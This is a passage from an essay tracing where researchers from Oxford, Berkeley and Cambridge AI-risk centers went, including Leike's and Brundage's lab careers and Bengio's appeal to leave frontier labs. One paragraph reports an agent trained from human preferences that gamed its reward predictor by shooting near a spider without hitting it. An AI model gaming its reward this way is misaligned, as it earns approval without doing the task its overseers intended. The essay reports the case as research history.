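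The scholars' accounts also can't show how the program affected their careers. The scholars could describe their days accurately, but nobody yet knew where the two years would lead, and nobody could observe what they would have done elsewhere. Hadshar thought much of the value would only become clear later and that the first cohort's next jobs were the best information so far.

After the 2019 summer fellowship, Daniel asked the 11 fellows to make this comparison themselves. They considered what they would have done otherwise and rated, from 1 to 10, how much better or worse they felt about the fellowship. Ten answered 9 or 10 and the other answered 8. Daniel reported the results in a comment on Sevilla (2019), *My experience on a summer research programme*, but he doubted that such impressions were a valid measure of the program's worth, which he thought would depend on things like later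 careers. A fellow who has just had an enjoyable summer may also imagine the alternative as duller than it would have been.

Still, the survey has some value because Daniel could compare its results with his own experience as a fellow in 2018. The program had different organizers that year, and he had often felt lonely and wanted more supervision. For 2019, he and Hadshar gave every fellow a mentor and arranged activities to encourage collaboration. Seven fellows called the mentoring very valuable and three called it valuable. Daniel was confident that he would have given much lower ratings the year before. So the summer fellowship could be quite different from one year to the next, even at the same office.

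Jaime Sevilla, who wrote the account, was finishing a degree in mathematics and computer science when he applied. During the fellowship he co-wrote a paper on what quantum computing might mean for AI alignment and revised his career plan. He then applied for seven jobs and grants and won one of the grants. He also learned more about whether research suited him, which Daniel thought was one of the program's main benefits. Daniel knew of at least one fellow whom this had helped to turn down a job at an effective altruist organization. He counted that decision among the summer's most valuable results, though it would not appear in a list of where alumni went.

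Two readers of Sevilla's account, Siebe Rozendal and Denise Melchin, were less impressed with such programs. Rozendal pointed out that young organizations often ran them with little experience, and that an internship elsewhere might offer better supervision and contacts outside effective altruism. Melchin worried that students would give up better options because they expected the fellowship to advance their careers. Daniel agreed that people in the movement overestimated the value of working at its own organizations, but he expected to write references for one or two of the summer fellows within weeks.

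### Everyone in a photograph

Following a group chosen before the outcomes were known is a fairer test than listing alumni. One such group is the nine people named in the caption of a photograph that Sandberg prints from the 2017 launch of FHI's Governance of AI Program. The program is now the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and in November 2026 its *Team* page listed the current posts of four of the nine.

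| Person in the 2017 photograph | What followed |
|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Senior director of frontier strategy and governance, Google DeepMind |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI, then chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute and AI adviser to the prime minister |
| Ben Garfinkel | Executive director of GovAI |
| Baobao Zhang | Associate professor of political science, Syracuse University |
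| Nick Bostrom | Director of FHI until it closed in 2024, then continued research and writing |
| Carrick Flynn | Ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022 and lost the Democratic primary; no later post found |
| Tanya Singh | Stayed in operations at FHI until June 2022; no later post found |
| Roxanne Heston | No later post found |
| Laura Pomarius | No later post found |

Of the nine people, only Dafoe is known to be at a frontier lab now, and Leung has worked at one. The true number at labs today is between one and five, depending on how many of Flynn, Singh, Heston and Pomarius have joined one. Relying on GovAI's page alone would make the group's careers look more successful, because it lists people who still have a formal link to the organization, and all four of the people it covers have prominent jobs.

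Even so, three of the nine (Dafoe, Leung and Garfinkel) now hold senior posts in AI governance at a company, a government body and a nonprofit. That's a high proportion for a small university group, whatever the others are doing. The program was also very early, and when a field of a few dozen people grows quickly, many of its senior posts are likely to go to those who were there at the start, whether or not their first employer taught them much.

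The photograph is an imperfect sample, because Sandberg chose it for a history he published in 2024, when some of the people in it were already well known, and it may not show everyone who worked on the program. The nine also had very different relationships with FHI. Bostrom ran FHI and Dafoe arrived to set up the program, so neither was a trainee. Singh held several senior operations roles and was at times Bostrom's assistant. Flynn had a law degree from Yale when he volunteered to help with basic office work. He had other options, so this suggests that he was committed to FHI's goals before it had done anything for him.

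### Short contracts and the hiring freeze

FHI gave people contracts of two or three years because it was almost impossible to fire anyone at Oxford. Sandberg writes that this let the institute take chances on unusual candidates and part with those who didn't fit. He estimates that "maybe about 30%" of people got an offer to extend their first contract. If he is right, most had to leave even if they wanted to stay. His estimate is from memory and covers FHI jobs in general, but the share was similar among the first ten research scholars, three of whom stayed on.

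The short contracts make it harder to tell whether ambition or FHI's influence led a person to leave. Someone who moved to a think tank after two years may have found a better job, or their contract may have ended. Sandberg thinks the short terms also favored people who loved the work over those who wanted a secure academic career. If so, FHI's alumni would be unusually willing to take jobs at new organizations, partly because of who chose to join FHI.

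The first ten scholars were leaving by the autumn of 2020, around the end of their two-year program. The Faculty of Philosophy then froze hiring and fundraising, just after FHI had advertised about eight places for a third cohort, with interviews planned for October and a start in the spring of 2021. Ough reports that the freeze covered research scholars as well as staff, though FHI occasionally negotiated exceptions, so it isn't clear how many of the places it filled. The summer fellowship didn't open in 2021. Open Philanthropy had recommended about £1.3 million specifically for hiring future scholars, so money wasn't the main obstacle.

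Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the faculty had designed the restrictions to stifle FHI. The university gave him only a general statement about reviewing its research structures, and the faculty's chair declined to comment. FHI seems partly to blame. Ó hÉigeartaigh, its former administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", and Sandberg admits that it put too little effort into university politics. It had also grown larger than the faculty and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers, which would have strained relations even if everyone had followed procedure.

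The restrictions gave people practical reasons to leave. Jan Kulveit, who had led a project forecasting the spread of COVID-19, was offered philanthropic funding to expand it worldwide. Part of the money was for outside software engineers, and accepting it through the university proved too difficult, so the expansion never happened. The governance team left Oxford in 2021. Cotton-Barratt resigned that August, praising Bostrom's intellectual leadership in his letter but criticizing him for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. When Singh left in June 2022, FHI's headcount was back to what it had been when she arrived in 2017. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it wouldn't renew the remaining contracts.

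FHI partly intended for its people to move on to work elsewhere. It had a general policy of starting work on neglected topics and then, in Sandberg's phrase, "setting it free" once others had taken them up. Its scholars program let people leave early for other opportunities, and several junior researchers went on secondment to government while FHI still employed them. On the scholars program's page, FHI said it hoped many scholars would work in or near its own research areas, and it suggested research, policy, grant-making and community-building as possible careers.

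But FHI also wanted to keep some of the people it trained. It had started the scholars program because it couldn't find enough suitable candidates for its own interdisciplinary work, and it took three of the first ten scholars back into its own teams. It chose short contracts to make hiring less risky, not to supply other institutions with staff. Sandberg is proud of what the junior researchers did after they left, but he says losing them severely reduced the institute.

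The answer also depends on when someone left. The first scholars were in a two-year program, and FHI would have expected most of them to move on even if the faculty had been friendlier. From 2021, the freeze pushed out people FHI would have liked to keep and stopped it from replacing them. Its alumni were therefore looking for work just as frontier labs, governments and new nonprofits were hiring more people to work on AI risk. FHI had planned for turnover, but not for losing so many people at once, and it had no control over how many employers would want them.

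## What can be reconstructed for the two Cambridge centers

Less information is available about the two Cambridge centers than about Berkeley's center, which lists its alumni with their current jobs, or FHI, which published the plans of its first scholars. In January 2025 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk listed its 29 alumni and their former posts, but not where they went. Twenty had been research associates or senior research associates, six had been research assistants, and the other three had run the center or its programs.

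The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) has no alumni list, though its *Completed Projects* page gives dates for a few former staff, such as Karina Vold, a research fellow from 2017 to 2020. On a jobs page from early 2023, CFI told applicants that its staff had won "tenure and other positions" at institutions including Toronto, Glasgow, the London School of Economics and Oxford. All four are universities, but CFI was advertising an academic post, so it had reason to mention academic successes. The page also predates most of the hiring that followed ChatGPT.

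### Comparing staff lists

Without a record of where people went, one can compare a center's staff page with a later one and look up the current posts of those missing. CSER's page from January 2025 named ten researchers. In May 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff* page, which covers both centers, listed 27 people. Only two of them, CSER's director, Amadae, and Shahar Avin, were at CSER. The list is probably incomplete, since otherwise CSER would have lost nine of its ten researchers in 16 months. It also omits Henry Shevlin, who still had a post at CFI that month. Because a missing name doesn't show that someone left, the table includes only people with some other record of their career.

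| Person | Cambridge post | Move | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahar Avin | Researcher, CSER | Seconded to AISI in 2024 | At CSER, May 2026 |
| Jess Whittlestone | Senior researcher, CSER and CFI | Left for a think tank in 2022 | Still there, June 2026 |
| Henry Shevlin | Associate director, CFI | Joined Google DeepMind in May 2026, kept his CFI post | In both posts, August 2026 |
| Haydn Belfield | Project manager, CSER | Advised governments and companies while at CSER | Unclear |
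| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Executive director, CSER | Moved to CFI | At CFI, May 2026 |

Whittlestone and Ó hÉigeartaigh are the only two people in the table who are on CSER's alumni list. The other 27 alumni are unaccounted for, far too many to estimate what share went to labs or government. Leaving CSER also doesn't always mean leaving the institute it belongs to. The Institute for Technology and Humanity, which includes both centers, lists Ó hÉigeartaigh as an associate director of CFI.

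Avin went to work for the UK government and Shevlin for a frontier lab. Both kept their university posts, so an alumni list like CHAI's would leave them out.

### Avin's secondment to government

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the UK government announced grants for research on protecting society from AI risks such as deepfakes and cyberattacks. CSER reported that Avin would join AISI on secondment, a temporary move in which he would keep his CSER post, to lead the program with Christopher Summerfield, one of AISI's research directors. The two opened the competition for the grants that October. In AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, they wrote that the field covers the wider risks to society from using AI, beyond what any individual model can do.

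Avin was unusually well suited to this job because he knew about both research funding and AI risk. According to CSER's *Shahar Avin* page, he wrote his doctoral thesis on how to allocate public money rationally among research projects. He wrote it in Cambridge's department of history and philosophy of science, not at CSER. The University of Cambridge's *Shahar Avin* page also lists him as a lead author of two reports on AI risk, from 2018 and 2020, and he probably learned most of what he knew about the subject during his years at CSER.

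It isn't clear when the secondment ended. Avin was a senior research associate at CSER in April 2025, and by May 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Shahar Avin* page listed him as an assistant research professor. AISI got an experienced person quickly, and CSER presumably got him back with a better understanding of how government chooses what to fund. The grants could also have effects long after the secondment, since the money went to researchers elsewhere. But the government had already decided to offer them, so Avin's contribution was to how well AISI designed the program and chose the projects, which is hard to measure.

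### Whittlestone's move to a think tank

Whittlestone left Cambridge entirely. According to the biography beside a video by Park, Whittlestone and colleagues, she had been deputy director of AI: Futures and Responsibility, a program the two centers ran together. In December 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) announced that she would become its head of AI policy in March 2022. She was one of its first two hires after the founding team.

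Her move to CLTR was partly a return to advising government. Before Cambridge she had worked for the Behavioural Insights Team, advising government departments on their use of data and evidence, according to CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2021). She had also worked with CLTR while at Cambridge, since Leverhulme CFI's *Jess Whittlestone* page lists her as a co-author of *Future Proof*. Cambridge may have added a specialty in AI and a way to meet CLTR's founders.

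She seems to have had reasons for not joining a lab. According to TIME, she is aware that many people in AI safety and governance work in industry and may have conflicts of interest. So a researcher who isn't at a lab may have stayed out by choice, not because no lab wanted them.

GovAI's page on Jess Whittlestone still listed the same job for her in June 2026. This is fairly weak confirmation, because the biography there matches CSER's older biography word for word.

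A permanent departure gives the new employer all of someone's working time, unlike a secondment. Whittlestone could build up CLTR's AI policy work from the start, which would have been difficult on a one-year secondment. The move also hurt Cambridge more than a secondment would have, because both centers lost the deputy director of their joint program.

### Shevlin's two employers

Shevlin joined Google DeepMind without giving up his university post. Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role* reports that he would work on machine consciousness, relationships between humans and AI, and readiness for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a person can), while continuing to teach and do research at CFI part-time. His CV, *Henry Shevlin* (2026), dates the DeepMind job from May 2026 and gives no end date for his post as CFI's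 associate director for education. He stopped directing CFI's research program on kinds of intelligence in June. In August, *Are Chatbots Conscious?*, an episode of the podcast Prosthetic Gods, still introduced him with both his DeepMind and CFI titles.

CFI probably changed what he worked on. His doctoral thesis was on consciousness, perception and short-term memory, and he taught at a New York college until he came to Cambridge in May 2017. The first AI papers in his list of selected publications are two from 2019, one written with the CFI philosopher Marta Halina and the other with Halina, Vold and Matthew Crosby. The papers dealt with the limits of machine intelligence and the use of psychological terms to describe AI. He may already have been interested in such questions, since he had shared a thesis prize from FHI in 2015.

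Google also knew of him well before it hired him. In 2022 it gave him $50,000 for work on language models and empathy, and a shorter profile by Shevlin (2026) lists a talk at a Google workshop on AI consciousness in 2025. At CFI he had time to do research that interested the company, though there's no public account of who suggested him for the job. NDTV's *Google DeepMind just hired an actual philosopher. Here's why that matters* reports that he looked forward to the "resources and urgency" of a leading lab.

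While it lasts, a joint post lets knowledge pass between the lab and the university. DeepMind gets a philosopher who is still in touch with academic research, and CFI's students get a teacher who sees how a lab works. But Shevlin also teaches the ethics of large language models, and one of the main companies making them now pays him, so Whittlestone's worry about conflicts of interest applies to teaching as well as research. A full move to DeepMind would at least avoid the conflict in teaching.

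### Belfield and advising from a university post

Advising is the hardest role to see in a career history because the adviser doesn't change jobs. According to his University of Oxford page, Haydn Belfield, who started at CSER in January 2017, has advised the British, American and Singaporean governments, the EU, the UN, the OECD and technology companies. He was also writing an Oxford doctorate on why some arms control agreements work better than others, and what this means for international agreements on AI.

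Belfield, too, had political experience before he came to Cambridge. He had been a senior researcher for a Labour member of the shadow cabinet and had worked on election and referendum campaigns. He had also been the first development director of the Centre for Effective Altruism. CSER gave him a research position from which to advise governments.

It isn't clear where Haydn Belfield works now. CSER listed him as staff in January 2025, but the institute's incomplete list from May 2026 omits him. His Oxford profile still placed him at CSER that month, and his University of Cambridge page placed him at CFI in July 2025. The Cambridge biography refers to his "past six years" at CSER, which suggests that it dates from about 2023. He may well have left since then.

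While they held posts at Cambridge, Whittlestone, Belfield, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Avin advised the EU by writing a comment on its AI regulation with three others. Shevlin co-wrote BIG-bench, a large set of tests for language models, with many others. He has also advised AstraZeneca, Citigroup, Accenture and Vodafone on AI.

An adviser can reach many organizations this way but has no authority in any of them, so officials can ignore the advice. Avin, by contrast, helped run AISI's program. It is also hard to trace a decision to advice. Belfield's long list of governments shows that people wanted to hear from him, but not whether they did anything differently afterwards.

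### Teaching people who already have jobs

CFI's master's courses reach many more people than its research posts do. The larger one, the Master of Studies (MSt) in AI Ethics and Society, is a two-year part-time course that Leverhulme CFI's *Master of Studies* page describes as designed for professionals. The University of Cambridge's *Ethical and social thinking for the age of AI* page gives a planned cohort of about 65 for the course starting in September 2027, with an average of four applications per place. One full cohort would be more than twice the size of CSER's whole alumni list. Shevlin's CV mentions oversight of more than 100 graduate students, about as many as one would expect with two MSt cohorts studying at once.

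Many applicants work for technology companies, and others come from government, finance, education and health. Students spend four separate weeks in Cambridge and attend online sessions in between. In the second year they write a 15,000-word dissertation and meet a supervisor five times. The course covers privacy, fairness, safety, accountability and regulation, among other subjects. Long-term risk is a small part of it, so most graduates probably wouldn't describe themselves as working on existential risk.

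Neither CFI nor the university gives figures for what MSt graduates do next. Such figures might be of little use anyway, since a product manager could take the course, return to the same job and make better decisions about which products to release. Some students hope to move into ethics or policy, but the course also selects for this interest. Applicants must show a commitment to the ethical use of AI, and some already work in the area. Comparing graduates with applicants who narrowly missed a place could show whether the course itself made a difference.

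The second course is closer to research training. According to Leverhulme CFI's *MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data & Algorithms* page, students study full-time for nine months and write three individually supervised essays. They also argue both sides of policy disputes and act out international negotiations on AI. One graduate, Mathilda Mulert, realized during the course that she wanted to do a PhD.

Another graduate, Jai Patel, says the course helped him get a full-time job at the AI Safety Institute, partly through the network he gained and "the signal of the master's programme". The signal is a form of selection effect, because an employer can take a Cambridge degree as evidence of ability whatever the student learned there. Patel also credits the teaching, saying that CFI helped him see connections that specialists often missed. His account is evidence that the course can lead to a government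 job, but CFI chose his comments to attract applicants, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

The MSt has a different kind of influence from a research post. CFI paid Shevlin to work on AI for nine years, and he built a career on that work. MSt students pay to study alongside their jobs, and the course will probably change how most of them do those jobs more than which jobs they have. Small changes in several hundred workplaces could still greatly affect how companies use AI, but they would have little to do with alignment research. Adding these graduates to the alumni total would hide what happened to the much smaller number of researchers.

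### Why Cambridge looks different from Berkeley and Oxford

About a quarter of CHAI's known alumni were working at frontier labs in 2026, and the first FHI scholars whose later posts are known went into policy or ethics. The confirmed Cambridge moves look more like FHI's, with one person at a lab part-time, one seconded to government and one at a think tank. Some of the contrast with CHAI may come from gaps in the records, since the 27 CSER alumni whose destinations are unknown could include several lab employees.

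CSER's wider remit probably accounts for part of the difference, since a specialist in pandemics or climate change would have had little reason to join an AI lab. The *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report*, from 2020, describes a workshop on biological engineering and the recruitment of researchers from "any relevant field". More recently, CSER's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)* notice advertised a post paid for by an environmental foundation. Four of the 29 alumni (Whittlestone, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Matthijs Maas and John Burden) signed the comment to the EU, so at least four worked on AI policy. The real number is probably higher.

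This can't explain CFI's record, because CFI has worked on AI from the start. Academic discipline is a better explanation. CHAI trained computer scientists, whom labs hire in large numbers, while CFI employed many philosophers and social scientists, whose usual next step is a university post. Shevlin had been at CFI for nine years before a lab offered him a job as a philosopher. Discipline isn't an absolute barrier, though, since Dafoe, a political scientist, reached a senior post at DeepMind much earlier.

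Location explains less, and it can't explain differences between Cambridge and Oxford, which are about equally far from London, where Google DeepMind and AISI have their main offices. Being close to London may have made Avin's secondment and Shevlin's joint post more practical, since neither had to move far. But joint posts also exist at Berkeley, such as Dragan's with DeepMind.

The Cambridge centers are still open, which also affects the comparison with FHI. Because FHI has closed, nobody can split their time between it and a lab, or return to it from a secondment. Avin and Shevlin could take outside work and keep their places at Cambridge. If their centers had also closed, both would now count as alumni, and Cambridge would appear to have sent more people to government and the labs.

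## Careers inside the frontier labs

We can't tell what someone did at a frontier lab just from knowing that they took a job there. A person on a safety team might change how the company trains and releases its models, or might write papers that nobody in charge reads. We can look for a decision, team, policy or hire that resulted from that person's work, and check who says so. An independent report is usually more reliable than the person's or the company's own account, because people have reason to exaggerate their part and companies have reason to advertise their safety work.

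Five people from FHI and CHAI have had prominent careers at frontier labs. Four left a center for a lab, and the fifth, Anca Dragan, is a CHAI professor who took a lab post.

| Person | Link to a center | Lab career | What goes back to them | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | FHI postdoc for about six months | DeepMind until 2021, OpenAI 2021–2024, Anthropic since May 2024 | OpenAI's superalignment team, which he co-led | OpenAI, the press and Leike |
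| Miles Brundage | FHI postdoc | OpenAI, about 2018 to October 2024 | External red teaming and the first system cards | Brundage |
| Allan Dafoe | Set up FHI's governance program in 2017 | Google DeepMind, senior director as of November 2026 | Job title only | GovAI, which he founded |
| Rohin Shah | CHAI PhD student, finished in 2020 | Google DeepMind, research scientist as of September 2026 | Job title and team only | CHAI |
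| Anca Dragan | CHAI faculty member | Google DeepMind, head of AI safety and alignment | Job title only | Not on CHAI's page |

### Jan Leike at three labs

Leike has the best-documented lab career of the five, but a center played only a small part in it. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), he says he became interested in AI safety around 2012, when he was a master's student in Germany working on software verification and reading about AI online.

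Leike went on to a doctorate in Australia under the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, studying AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every possible computer program as an explanation of what it observes. No real computer could run it, but researchers can prove things about how it would behave. He showed that AIXI isn't optimal in any objective sense, because its behavior depends on an arbitrary choice in its definition. He also worked with MIRI on how agents of this kind could learn to predict each other. By the time he came to Oxford, around 2016, he had already chosen the field, trained for it and worked with one of its few organizations.

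Jan Leike worked at FHI for about six months. He told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, that he went there to continue with theory, then decided that experiments were more valuable and that DeepMind was a better place to do them. Progress elsewhere seems to have changed his mind, especially DeepMind's success in training neural networks to play Atari games and Go. DeepMind was just building up its technical safety team, and all three of the company's founders interviewed him. He doesn't mention a recommendation from anyone at FHI.

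Leike stayed in contact with FHI after his job there ended. In March 2018 he was still a research associate there, and he said that DeepMind's safety team was collaborating with the institute. Sandberg also lists a 2021 paper that Leike wrote with Dafoe, Carina Prunkl and three others on requiring AI researchers to discuss the social impact of their work. Leike probably benefited more from the colleagues he found through FHI than from the training he got there.

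At DeepMind, Leike worked on how to give a machine a goal that people can recognize but can't easily write down. In 2017 he and five colleagues from DeepMind and OpenAI published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. In their method, a person watches pairs of short video clips of a system's behavior and picks the better clip in each pair. A neural network called a reward predictor learns from these choices which behavior the person would prefer. The system then learns by trial and error to get the highest score it can from the predictor. The researchers used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

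The method can fail if people stop giving feedback while the agent is still learning. The agent starts doing things not covered by the predictor's training data, and the predictor scores them wrongly but with high confidence. In one Atari game, the agent learned to stand next to a spider, start shooting and then turn away. The predictor gave it points each time because a hit seemed imminent, but the spider survived.

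By December 2019 Leike led DeepMind's agent alignment team, one of three in its technical artificial general intelligence (AGI) safety group. His team was trying to extend the same approach to tasks too complicated for a person to judge unaided.

Leike moved to OpenAI in early 2021 and became its head of alignment. In July 2023 OpenAI announced that he and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, would lead a "superalignment" team with 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The CHAI alumnus Daniel Filan interviewed him that month about the plan, which was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person (*Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan 2023). The team gave itself four years to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people.

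Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities (Fortune, 2024). The team reportedly never got the computing power OpenAI had promised. Leike joined Anthropic later that May, and there is no sign that he has left.

The superalignment team is the clearest example of work inside a lab that can be traced to a former member of a center, Leike, since he, OpenAI and the press agree on who led it. But the team lasted only ten months, and its resources depended on executives he couldn't overrule. FHI, where he had spent half a year preparing for a different kind of research, deserves little of the credit.

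### Miles Brundage at OpenAI

Brundage had also chosen his field before he came to Oxford. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, written when he left the company in October 2024, he says he decided about 12 years earlier to work on something close to OpenAI's mission. He also describes a doctorate at Arizona State University on the social side of science and technology, and some time at the US Department of Energy. When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, he stayed up all night writing down his thoughts about it.

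FHI seems to have done more for Brundage than for Leike. In 2017 it held a workshop on how criminals and hostile governments might use AI, and Brundage became the first author of the resulting report, published in 2018. His co-authors included Shahar Avin of CSER, Ben Garfinkel of FHI and Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. Brundage joined OpenAI at about the time the report came out. The timing is good evidence that working on the report with OpenAI staff helped him get the job. But he had followed OpenAI since the day it was announced, and might well have got to know its staff without FHI.

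He started as a research scientist on OpenAI's policy team, became head of policy research, and ended as senior adviser for AGI readiness, advising the company's executives and board. He credits his teams with starting OpenAI's external red teaming program, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave before its release. He also credits them with driving the first several system cards, the documents in which OpenAI describes a model's risks and how it tested for them.

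These are the most specific achievements that any of the five people can point to, but the evidence for them is Brundage's own account. His post thanks OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and several other employees for comments on earlier versions. Their comments make his claims about his teams somewhat more believable, since informed colleagues had a chance to object, but also make it more likely that he softened his criticisms.

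OpenAI disbanded both Leike's team and Brundage's when their leaders left. It moved Brundage's economic researchers under its new chief economist and distributed everyone else among other teams. Some of the projects went to a new mission alignment team under Joshua Achiam, one of Abbeel's former students. Red teaming and system cards are procedures, though, so other staff could continue them without Brundage. If Brundage's account is right, changing how a company releases its models may have had a more lasting effect than leading a safety team.

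His part in hiring is less clear, because he mentions managing dozens of people but doesn't say which of them he recruited. Jade Leung of FHI's governance program also went to OpenAI, but it isn't clear whether he was involved in her move.

### Three people at Google DeepMind

Of the lab jobs, Dafoe's is the closest match to a center's work. He was already a professor when he arrived at FHI in 2017, so the institute didn't train him in the usual sense, but it gave him somewhere to build a new field. He published his program's first research agenda in 2018, and by 2021 the program was the institute's largest team. He later co-wrote a proposal for a "windfall clause", under which companies would share extreme profits from AI with the rest of humanity. He also wrote a paper with Waqar Zaidi on the lessons of the Baruch Plan, a failed 1946 proposal for international control of nuclear weapons.

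Dafoe is Google DeepMind's senior director of frontier strategy and governance. He still works on the subject he worked on at FHI, now at one of the companies whose decisions about it matter most. We can't tell from his title what he decided. He may have changed how the company handles dangerous capabilities, or he may mostly write advice that others are free to ignore.

Dafoe may have helped others from GovAI get jobs at Google DeepMind. GovAI's team page lists three more affiliates who work there: Joslyn Barnhart, Andrew Trask and William Isaac, who heads the company's ethics research. But the page doesn't give the dates when they joined either organization. Some of them may have been at the company before Dafoe, or may have become affiliates because they already worked there, so it would be wrong to count them as his hires.

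Shah, similarly, was already convinced that safe AI was important when he joined the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), according to the center. CHAI gave him a way to act on that belief. He worked on systems that learn to help a person without knowing at first what the person wants. He also wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly summary of new research. It had more than 600 subscribers, a sizable readership in a field that was still small, and would have made him known to the people who were hiring.

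CHAI lists Shah on Google DeepMind's technical AGI safety team but doesn't mention any project or decision of his there. His entry may also be out of date, as Alex Turner's is. Shah's case is good evidence that CHAI's students can get onto a lab's safety team, but not of what they change there.

Unlike the other four, Dragan helped shape her center. She had a doctorate in robotics from Carnegie Mellon before CHAI existed, and at Berkeley she founded her own lab on how robots and people interact. That work alone would have given any lab reason to hire her. CHAI may still have affected which job she took, since she helped Russell and Hadfield-Menell turn questions about robots into questions about alignment.

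A professor's move can also affect the center's students. Dragan can introduce them to people at Google DeepMind and tell them which problems the company is struggling with, but a second job leaves her less time to supervise them. There's little sign so far of her students going on to work there. CHAI's page names her as an adviser or mentor of three alumni, Hadfield-Menell, Lawrence Chan and Erdem Biyik, and lists none of them at a lab. But the page omits some students' advisers, including Shah's.

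Like Henry Shevlin at Cambridge, Dragan has kept her university post. CHAI's page lists only her Berkeley roles, so it doesn't show whether she still holds the lab post.

### What these careers can and can't show

Brundage's career is evidence that people from the centers could affect the labs. He went from a university postdoc to a lab and, by his own account, changed how the lab tests its models before release.

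But five careers can't show how often alumni change something at a lab, especially since these five are known because they reached senior or visible posts. Only two of the nine people in the 2017 photograph of FHI's governance program are known to have worked at a frontier lab, and about a quarter of CHAI's known alumni were at one in 2026. Most people at labs don't run a team. An estimate would require following everyone who joined a lab, including those whose proposals weren't adopted.

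Public records also show some kinds of influence better than others. We know a lot about Leike's and Brundage's views of OpenAI because both explained why they left. Someone who stays and privately tries to persuade a colleague to delay a release leaves no such record, whether or not they succeed. The thin evidence on Shah, Dafoe and Dragan may therefore reflect how labs treat internal discussions more than how much the three have achieved.

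### Whether safety staff reduce the risk

Even if alumni do change what labs do, their presence may not make the world safer. In 2019, Leike argued that people working on alignment should be part of the projects that build AGI, because safety can't be added at the end. He thought alignment would depend on the whole training procedure, which only people who understood the technology in detail could get right, so theorists outside the labs couldn't simply hand them a better algorithm.

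Brundage adds that the law leaves many important decisions about frontier AI to the companies, so the attitudes of their staff matter more than they would in a regulated industry. He thinks every role at OpenAI, including work on products, contributes to its culture. If he is right, a safety-minded engineer could do some good without joining a safety team.

People who work inside the labs can also recruit others. In 2018 Leike said that DeepMind wanted to hire more safety researchers but couldn't find enough people who cared about safety and had a doctorate in machine learning or similar experience. He thought a lack of people was a much bigger problem than a lack of money, and that those who tried to work independently too early tended not to succeed. CHAI was producing roughly the graduates he wanted, but FHI, which had philosophers and freedom to explore, mostly was not.

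Critics reply that the same people help the companies they are trying to restrain, because a respected safety researcher makes a lab look responsible to governments and to graduates deciding where to work. This effect partly explains the recruiting that defenders count as a benefit. Researchers may also lose credibility by joining a company. Brundage noticed that people often dismiss warnings about rapid progress as hype when they come from industry.

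Safety research can also speed up AI development. Leike hoped that learning from human preferences would eventually help people give advanced AI systems the right goals. He also said that its short-term use was to solve problems that had been difficult before, and the technique turned out to be commercially valuable. CHAI's page describes learning from human ratings as a popular way to fine-tune language models like GPT. If the success of ChatGPT intensified the race between companies, this safety research may have contributed to the danger. A defender could answer that the labs would have released chatbots anyway, and that chatbots trained without human feedback would have been harder to control.

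In 2018 Leike was not very worried about speeding up AI development. He thought people were too reluctant to do ordinary AI research and should focus on building their skills before switching to safety. That advice made more sense when the labs were small and the technology seemed far from dangerous. By 2026 speeding up development was riskier, and several safety researchers had concluded that they could no longer justify working at a lab.

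### Bengio's appeal

On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks helped make current AI possible, asked safety-minded staff at frontier AI companies to leave. He addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He wrote that he had once dismissed warnings himself because he needed to believe that his life's work wasn't harmful.

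Bengio accepts that staff have good reasons to stay, above all their access to information and resources. But he thinks the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship. The heads of the labs acknowledge the danger in public. A week before the appeal, Altman and Amodei gave speeches to the UN Security Council that Bengio found very similar to his own. He thinks they act as if they have no choice.

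The usual defense is that someone less responsible, whether China or a rival American company, would otherwise build these systems first. Bengio rejects this because he thinks no country or company is prepared to build them safely, so it matters less which one wins. He also doubts that governments will regulate the companies in time. His alternative is to work for organizations without shareholders, such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. He reported that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

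Bengio has an interest in the answer, since LawZero needs the kind of people he is urging to leave. But the money makes his proposal more practical than it would have been a few years earlier. When Leike left FHI, DeepMind offered better conditions for experiments than any university institute. A nonprofit with hundreds of millions of dollars can offer a researcher much more than those institutes could, though not access to a lab's unreleased models.

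Leike's and Brundage's resignations offer only limited support for Bengio's appeal. Leike objected to how OpenAI ranked its priorities, but he went straight to another frontier lab, so he evidently still thought alignment research belonged inside a company, if it was the right one. Brundage did leave the industry. He wanted more time for his own topics, found the limits on what he could publish too tight, and thought people were right to question policy ideas from someone with a financial stake. He also felt he had already told OpenAI's leaders most of what he thought they should do.

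Brundage still recommended OpenAI to others. He called working there "one of the most impactful things that most people could hope to do", although he believed that no frontier lab was ready for AGI. He wrote this in 2024, two years before Bengio, and may have changed his mind since. At the time, he objected to doing his own kind of work at a lab but didn't think that safety-minded people in general should leave.

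### People who stay

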